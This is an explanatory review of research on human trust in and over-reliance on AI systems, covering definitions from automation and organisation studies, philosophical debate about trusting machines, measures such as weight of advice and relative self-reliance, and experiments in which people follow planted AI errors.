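# Human trust in AI systems and over-reliance on them: what psychology, organisation studies and computer science have found

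## What do researchers mean by trust, reliance and over-reliance?

Researchers in psychology, organisation studies and computer science study when people act on an AI system's output, when they ignore it, and how often they choose wrongly. Psychologists and engineers first studied trust and reliance in the context of autopilots, ships and chemical plants. They coined many of the terms that researchers now apply to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

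*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations to nonexistent cases, unaware that an LLM had invented them. Reliance is acting on a system's output, as the lawyers did when they filed the brief. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system that could let one down. The brief does not show how much the lawyers trusted the model. They may have thought it was as good as a law library, or they may have doubted it but used its output to meet a deadline. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, in this case whether it could supply real citations.

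This was over-reliance, because the citations were false and the lawyers used them anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong or handing over a task that one should have kept. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. The lawyers were in much the same position, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case.

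### The four outcomes

An AI system's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can either follow it or not. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) classifies the four combinations as most experimenters do, but uses "adequate" where others use "appropriate".

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
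| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance on one's own judgement |

The table records outcomes but not the reasons for them. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a person who would get 80 right alone cannot tell which five the system gets wrong. This person does best by accepting every answer, even though doing so produces five cases of over-reliance. Counting cases of over-reliance therefore does not show how many decisions were foolish. That also depends on what the person could have found out and how much effort that would have taken.

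A second gap is that the left-hand column includes people who would have given the same answer without the AI, and so did not rely on it. Experimenters need special designs to separate agreement from reliance.

Some writers use "over-reliance" far more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, has a category called "overreliance and unsafe use". It covers users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI systems and become emotionally or materially dependent on them. This definition includes attachment to a companion chatbot and does not separate trust from reliance. It is reasonable enough for a catalogue of risks but of little use in an experiment, because a rise in "overreliance" might be a change in feeling, in behaviour or in both.

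### Where the concepts come from

Much of the thinking about people who supervise machines goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt with process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators are then mostly left to watch the system and take over when it fails.

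People are not well suited to monitoring an automated plant or to taking over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched the plant may be a beginner again when it breaks down and behaves abnormally. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies from 1950 onwards, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

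Bainbridge's most durable point is that a company installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. She called this an impossible task. She argued from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and not all of her argument applies to chatbots. A person reading an LLM's answers sees something new each time, so the half-hour limit applies loosely at best. The checking problem applies well to a patient who asks about a diagnosis because she cannot make one herself. It applies poorly to the lawyers, because confirming that a case exists is much easier than finding a useful one.

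Bainbridge also described the opposite failure. At one automated plant, the operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

Organisation scholars approached trust by studying employees who depend on colleagues and bosses. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Three perceived qualities of the other party increase this willingness. Ability is competence in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. An employee choosing a mentor looks for all three, because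 a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can ruin the employee's career, and a brilliant and honest one with no attachment to the employee may tell others about a failure the employee admitted in private.

Mayer and colleagues distinguished the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it. In their model, a person takes the risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and the result then changes how they see the other party. Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability. Employees may be able to predict that a boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but that does not make them willing to bring it. The definition applies only when the trusting person sees the other party as acting with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Researchers who apply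 the definition to software are therefore stretching it, unless the user sees the software as having a will of its own.

The standard vocabulary for how people behave towards automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the healthy cases, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each real one and can easily get into the habit of ignoring it. Abuse is the automation of functions by designers and managers without regard to the effect on the people who must work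 with them, which makes the operator's job a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may result from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

Researchers also divide people's errors with automation into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output without weighing other information. An error of omission is missing a problem that the person was counting on the system to flag. With a spell-checker, accepting a wrong correction is an error of commission, and overlooking a misspelt word that the program did not underline is an error of omission. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, can take either form. The lawyers made an error of commission when they relied on the false citations. If they had asked for a summary of a contract and missed a clause that the model left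 out, they would have made an error of omission, which would probably have been harder to catch because nothing on the page would have looked wrong.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) opens with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of the automation. It tried to explain both failures with the idea that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, so their trust needs to match what the system can do.

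They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. To distinguish trust from related concepts, they borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. Other factors intervene at each step. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Heavy workload or low confidence in one's own skill can also change behaviour without changing trust. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about LLMs, which people may rely on because they want to save time or simply explore what the system can do.

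People's attitudes towards automation may not predict how they behave when using it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if complacent attitudes led to poor monitoring. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, but that was a guess about one condition of one experiment.

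Their account describes the fit between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the overall match between the two. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if a user's trust hardly changes when a system gets much better or much worse. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Of the three, specificity seems the most useful for LLMs, which do some things better than others. A lawyer who has seen a model write clear prose for months may have good grounds for trusting its prose but none for trusting its citations.

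Lee and See also matched the qualities that Mayer and colleagues had listed to qualities of machines. Ability corresponds to performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, meaning why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Purpose therefore concerns the good will of the designers rather than that of the machine.

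### What each field asks

The disciplines would ask different questions about the same six false citations. A psychologist would ask whether the fluent text made the lawyers less wary, whether they were tired, and whether they thought of checking at all. Organisation scholars look at roles, incentives and accountability, so they would ask whose job it was to verify citations, whether anyone had paid hours to do it, and who answered for the brief once it was wrong. A computer scientist would ask why the system produced invented cases in the same confident form as real ones, and whether the interface could have given users a usable warning that a citation might be wrong. In practice, the disciplines overlap. Bainbridge was a psychologist writing in a control engineering journal, and Lee and See were engineers who built their account largely from social psychology and management research.

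### Is trust the right word?

Many philosophers think that trust is not the same as reliance. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. In one of his examples, a burglar relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine on Monday, as she always does. In another, a man with a chronic illness goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help with his pain. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner.

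Hatherley draws on accounts that distinguish trust from reliance by motive. For Russell Hardin, I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust requires good will. An AI system has no motives, so on any of these views it is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Hatherley also argues that trusting a doctor places the doctor under an obligation, and we blame a doctor who fails to meet it. When a diagnostic system errs, we look for someone else to blame, such as the designer, the supervising clinician or the hospital. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) connects this line of thought with betrayal, because a person who lets me down harms our relationship as well as the task. Hatherley thinks the European Union's expert group on "trustworthy AI" should speak of reliable AI instead.

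Other philosophers deny that only agents can be trusted. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that one form of trust is to stop asking whether a thing will do its job. Climbers trust a rope in this sense, and most people trust their online calendar. Viehoff (2023) argues in *Making Trust Safe for AI* that if only agents can be trusted, we also lose some of our ability to distrust machines, a drawback that defenders of the narrow view had overlooked. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) proposes a compromise in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the broad everyday sense of trust, but accepts the critics' point that calling AI trustworthy may encourage people to treat it as human.

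Hatherley's argument concerns trust between persons, and he expressly leaves trust in institutions aside. It is compatible with every finding about reliance, because those findings concern what people do. But it matters for questionnaires, because a patient who ticks "I trust this system" may expect it to be accurate, or may feel that it cares about her. The second belief is false however accurate the system is. Nguyen's account of trust seems closest to how over-reliance feels to the user, since it requires only that she has stopped questioning the machine, not that she believes in its good will.

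Computer scientists have tried to define trust in a way they can test. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the expectation that a system will keep a stated or implied contract. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they perceive it as capable of doing so and accept vulnerability to what it does. The contract might be to give correct answers, treat racial groups alike or protect privacy, and trusting a model to keep one contract doesn't imply trusting it to keep another. Trust also requires perceived risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

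Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who believes in a model's predictions because its interface looks polished. The user would believe in them just as much if they were worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the predictions happen to be good. Researchers can test for this by measuring a user's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The proposal is also partly consistent with the philosophers' view, since it reserves "trust" for systems to which the user attributes intent, whether or not they really have any, and calls the rest reliance.

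*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review that Michaela Benk co-wrote, presents calibrating trust to a system's capabilities as the way to limit both overtrust and mistrust. More recently, Benk and Sokol (2026) objected in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the field applies this idea far too broadly, and that this makes it harder for people and AI systems to adjust to each other.

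Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool deserved trust about which path was shorter, but perhaps the hiker should have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone with more experience. Following a recommendation is only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty, and research on calibration starts after the person has chosen it.

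Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory to explain where calibration works. In a small-world problem, the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences are all known or knowable. In a large-world problem, some of them are not, and the person may not yet have decided what to aim for. Calibration needs a correct answer for comparison, a stable benchmark and a fixed framing of the decision. An AI system that changes what its user wants also changes the benchmark. The table of four outcomes has the same limit. It can be used when the question is whether a citation is real, but advice on whether to leave a job doesn't clearly fit any of its rows.

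Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics, as in a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues based on statistical decision theory. They answer that such a framework assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark, which means somebody has already settled the problem. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it, and they do not hold that trust is irrelevant. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. The contract account can accommodate part of it, because the hiker had warranted trust in the contract "this path is shorter" but needed a different one, about safety. However, that account cannot provide a way to find out which contract the hiker should have wanted, and Benk and Sokol think that AI systems should help people do this.

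## How is over-reliance measured?

Most experimenters avoid the hiker's problem by asking questions with a known answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. They then have to find out what each participant would have answered without the AI. They usually do this with a judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists first used to study advice between people. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, receives advice, and then keeps or changes that answer.

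### The judge-advisor experiment

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran an experiment of this kind with 200 people from an online platform. Each participant read a hotel review, marked it as genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, and for about half of them the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction most. Participants could now change their answer, and they rated their confidence again. After two practice reviews with feedback, they judged 16 without feedback and then answered questions about their trust in the AI. They earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

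The model classified 86% of reviews correctly, but Schemmer and colleagues picked 16 reviews for the experiment, eight that it classified correctly and eight that it got wrong. A representative sample would have contained only about two errors per participant, too few to show how people respond to them. But a participant who trusted the AI as much as its real record justified would have trusted it too much in this experiment.

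Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. Someone who has committed to an answer has thought about the question, which a chatbot user often has not. Some experimenters therefore show the advice together with the question, but then they cannot tell who changed their mind. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Twenty asked for a first and a final answer, and four showed the advice from the start; some used both designs.

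### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. To measure over-reliance, researchers often look only at cases where the AI is wrong. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, defines over-reliance as the probability that a person agrees with the AI when it is wrong. Researchers can calculate this without asking for people's answers before they see the AI's, but it includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own.

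The switch fraction is how often people change to the AI's answer, as a share of the cases in which their first answer differed from it. This excludes coincidental agreement. It shows how much the AI influenced people's answers, but not whether it improved them.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley:

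weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, is told 80 as advice, and settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative score, and the score is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.

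A weight of 0.5 may be good or bad, depending on the correct answer. If the jar holds 75 sweets, the advice has cut the person's error from 35 to 15, but if it holds 45, the advice has raised it from 5 to 15. A group average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway, or half the group may have adopted the advice fully while the other half ignored it.

### Separating good switches from bad ones

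Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of scores that take account of whether the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Like the switch fraction, they exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical reason for this as well as a practical one. A doctor who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed the cancer anyway.

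Take a person who answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI, and who never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| First answers | Cases | What the person does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
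| Total | 100 | | 79 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20 = 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. The person would have got 70 cases right alone, and the AI would have got 80. The switch fraction is 21/30 = 0.70, because the person switched to the AI's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where the two initially disagreed.

The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the person's final answer agreed with it in 16, an over-reliance rate of 80%. But in ten of those 16 cases, the person had already made the same mistake. In the other ten cases where the AI was wrong, the person started with the correct answer and switched to the AI's wrong answer in six, a rate of 60%. Raees and Papangelis give a third formula, which divides those six cases by all 30 initial disagreements, for a rate of 20%. Anyone comparing experiments therefore has to check what the researchers divided by. Of the 22 experiments in the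 review, 13 reported over-reliance under that name and ten reported relative AI reliance.

Merging the two scores into one can hide how people's reliance changed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People accepted more good advice and also more bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers then compared cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ measurably between them, so there was no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from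 incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, people can improve an overall score just by following it more often.

The worked example has the same feature. The easiest way for the person to raise their score from 79 to 80 would have been to over-rely more, by accepting every answer the AI gave. Their relative self-reliance would then have fallen to zero. Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance is appropriate only if people do better with the AI than either they or the AI could do alone, and a score of 79 fails this standard.

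### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, pointed out a contradiction in published research. When people using an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count how often people accept the AI's errors often conclude that over-reliance caused most of the loss in performance.

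One approach separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree, which is 0.70 in the worked example. The approach then compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who must choose one of the two answers and makes perfect use of the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case.

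The comparison uses four scores, which we can work out for the example if we assume that the details of each case reveal who is right:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Here that is the AI, with 80.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score when she chooses case by case. She picks the right answer in all 30 disagreements and scores 90.
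- The mis-reliant benchmark is her score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, in 21 of the 30 disagreements. She accepts the 20 correct answers and one wrong one, and scores 89.
- The real person scores 79.

Guo and colleagues call the gap between 90 and 89 the reliance loss, and the gap between 89 and 79 the discrimination loss. They divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 10 here, to get 0.1 and 1.0. The ideal reliance level was 20/30, or about 0.67, so the person over-relied only slightly. Almost all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes would do little for this person, who needs help recognising them.

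If the cases instead contained no clue about who is right, a rational decision-maker would follow the AI in every disagreement, because it is right in 20 out of 30. The benchmark would fall to 80 and the ideal reliance level would be 1, so the same person with the same answers would be under-relying on the AI.

The hardest part to estimate is how much the details of a case reveal, because if every case is a different piece of text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating each outcome as fully predictable, as in the score of 90 above. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and check the estimates on data they have held back. Their main results use the upper limit, which overstates how well a rational decision-maker would do and could inflate the discrimination loss. They report reaching the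 same conclusions with the more cautious method.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had led to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this harmed their performance little compared with following it in the wrong cases. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

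The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, those who answered first relied on the AI closer to the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This supports the worry that judge-advisor experiments, by having people answer first, change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. It also suggests they may understate how poorly calibrated people's reliance is when they see the AI's answer straight away.

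Guo and colleagues measure losses in terms of what the person stands to gain. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, choosing the wrong one matters little. Liao presents the underlying choice as a comparison of expected utilities, where Pm is the person's estimate of the probability that the model is right, Ph is their estimate of the probability that they are right themselves, R is the reward for a correct answer and L is the loss from a wrong one:

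expected utility of relying = Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L

expected utility of not relying = Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (Pm − Ph) × (R + L), so the person should rely on the model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. Higher stakes make a bad choice worse, but in this simple version they do not change which choice is better. The calculation also leaves out the time and effort of checking an answer. If these were included, accepting some answers unchecked could be sensible when little is at stake.

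Guo and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. It covers a choice between two answers, so it does not fit the guess about the jar, where the person settled on a number in between. It also assumes that people form their own view and consult the AI before deciding, so someone who never reads the advice will appear in the data as having a low reliance level.

### What participants have to know

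Comparing people with a rational decision-maker is fair only if the decision-maker could have found the best answer from the information the participants received. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that many experiments do not meet this condition.

One example is a study in which people read a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. If the forecast gives a high chance of rain but the day stays dry, taking an umbrella was not a mistake. Researchers should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. For this to work, participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score each result, and enough about how likely the outcomes are to work out the best choice.

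Hullman and colleagues also describe an imaginary experiment in which 500 people decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with help from a model that predicts delays. The participants know the model is 80% accurate, and they see its confidence in each prediction. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Those who also see explanations follow more of the model's wrong predictions, and the imagined researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. But they never told the participants how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure meant, so even a perfect reasoner could not have calculated the chance of a delay.

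To find out how common the problem is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. Participants in such a study may do exactly what they are paid to do and still be judged biased.

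The hotel review experiment is too recent for that sample, but it seems open to the same objection. Schemmer and colleagues described the AI to participants in general terms but did not tell them how accurate it was, and two practice reviews could not have taught them much. When the AI gave correct advice without explanations, participants whose first answer was wrong kept it about 70% of the time. This counts as under-reliance, but it is hard to call it bad reasoning when the AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

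Participants bring some knowledge of their own, as travellers know something about delays, but Hullman and colleagues argue that relying on it would test whether people's beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They accept that an experiment that gives participants too little information can still show cause and effect, for example when people are assigned to groups at random and one group accepts more wrong answers. But it cannot show that people decided badly given what they knew. Most chatbot users do not know how often a chatbot is right about their kind of question, so an experiment that keeps participants equally ignorant may give a realistic picture of what people do, but it is weak evidence that they are irrational.

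Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on reliance has largely neglected realistic decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working system. The tasks included classifying leaves and finding the way through a maze. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer about a leaf loses a few cents at most, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how a doctor or lawyer would behave. Researchers who study AI in workplaces make more use of observation and interviews, which have different weaknesses.

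### Trust questionnaires

Many researchers also ask participants how much they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale. Two were general statements that the AI was trustworthy or that the participant could trust it. The others were about whether its support was reliable and whether it had the participant's interests at heart.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.89. But consistent answers may still predict behaviour poorly. The statement about the participant's interests also concerns the good will that Hatherley thinks an AI cannot have.

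In this experiment, average trust on the questionnaire was almost the same without explanations (4.45) as with them (4.40). However, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with explanations, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that explanations made no difference.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between how much people said on a questionnaire that they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice. The questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, but only 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so a high questionnaire score may partly reflect a lack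 of checking.

There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between how much people say they trust an AI and how much they rely on it. Participants give one rating for a whole session but decide separately about each case. People may also rely on a system they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues describe a judge who has had a bad experience with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but who still bases sentences on it because there is no alternative or because it takes away some of the responsibility. Even if trust perfectly predicted how often people follow an AI, it would not show whether they follow it in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

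### Conversations with language models

All the behavioural measures so far assume that a person has an answer, receives advice and then decides. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot may instead ask ten questions, take the structure from one reply and two citations from another, and rewrite the rest. She has no initial answer that researchers could compare with her final one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the model's influence in such a conversation is hard to locate, because the model can also affect how the user frames the problem and what she thinks to ask next.

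The model's output may also be partly right. The brief could contain a sound argument, four real cases and one invented one, and the lawyer might keep the argument and check only some of the cases. Researchers could measure agreement by word, claim or theme, with different results. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to say about a user who accepts a model's argument for one option but then chooses a different option. Liao lists several responses between adopting and rejecting an answer, such as using part of it, editing it, or taking inspiration from a single point.

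Reliance on an AI can go unnoticed when a person fully agrees with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people who already agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. They could then have a correct answer but a false belief about why it is correct. In a judge-advisor experiment, Schemmer and colleagues would leave this case out because the person and the AI agreed from the start.

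Many personal and moral questions, such as whether to leave a job, also have no agreed answer. Liao gives the example of a job applicant who asks a model to write a cover letter. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be factual, with a clear account of how it was written, and competing applicants care about fairness. They could all agree on what the letter says but disagree on whether the applicant relied on the model too much.

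Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's output people adopt, such as the number of words or suggestions. This is practical for writing and coding, but someone who copies 500 harmless words would score higher than someone who copies a single false citation. They also propose counting it as over-reliance when people rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted. This doesn't require a known correct answer, but it can mistake bad luck for over-reliance, because someone can follow good career advice and still be unlucky. It would also miss users who are happy with a false answer.

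Finally, they propose collecting more kinds of evidence, such as whether users click on sources, what follow-up questions they ask, how confident they are afterwards and, for emotional uses, how they feel. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They argue that researchers cannot tell from a final result whether a person had good reason to rely on the model or complied blindly, so they should look at what people do during the interaction.

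Liu and colleagues gave 77 people from two universities three tasks to do with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants ranked items by importance for survival in an emergency, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants could catch these with common sense in the ranking task, by reading the article in the summary task, and by searching online in the travel task. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and pauses of three seconds or more. The researchers measured over-reliance by how far the planted errors affected the final work, and used a clustering method to find behaviour patterns associated with over-reliance.

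In one study, people who relied less on a chatbot's errors read the task carefully at the start and moved around the page in small, specific steps, often editing what they had pasted. People who relied more on the errors tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections, jump to prominent parts of the page and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information.

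This last pattern suggests that follow-up questions may be a poor sign of care. A user who asks the same model whether it is sure has not consulted an independent source, and rereading a false answer does not make its errors easier to spot. Counting questions or measuring time spent on the answer could make an over-reliant user look careful.

The study shows correlations in a small group of mostly young people. They had to use the chatbot, and the researchers set the time limit so that participants would need its help, which probably encouraged copying. The method also depends on planted errors, which let Liu and colleagues identify the patterns that went with over-reliance. If the same patterns appear in other settings, software might detect over-reliance while a person is still working, even in conversations where nobody knows the right answer. It would have to record almost everything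 users do on the page. Liao thinks the field needs a measure that works across different uses of language models without such intensive tracking.

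## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

To measure how often people follow wrong advice, researchers usually plant the errors themselves, as Liu and colleagues did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using an automated aid in a simple flight simulator.

The 80 students in the experiment used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

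In *Automation*, her report to NASA on the experiment, Skitka reports that students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%).

Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid's users also underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid and over-relied on it at the same time.

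### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers. They extended the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate, by adding AI as a third system outside the brain. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they might with a calculator.

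Shaw and Nave took their seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions, which participants were less likely to recognise.

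Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on these puzzles, and most had a chatbot (GPT-4o) on the screen. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

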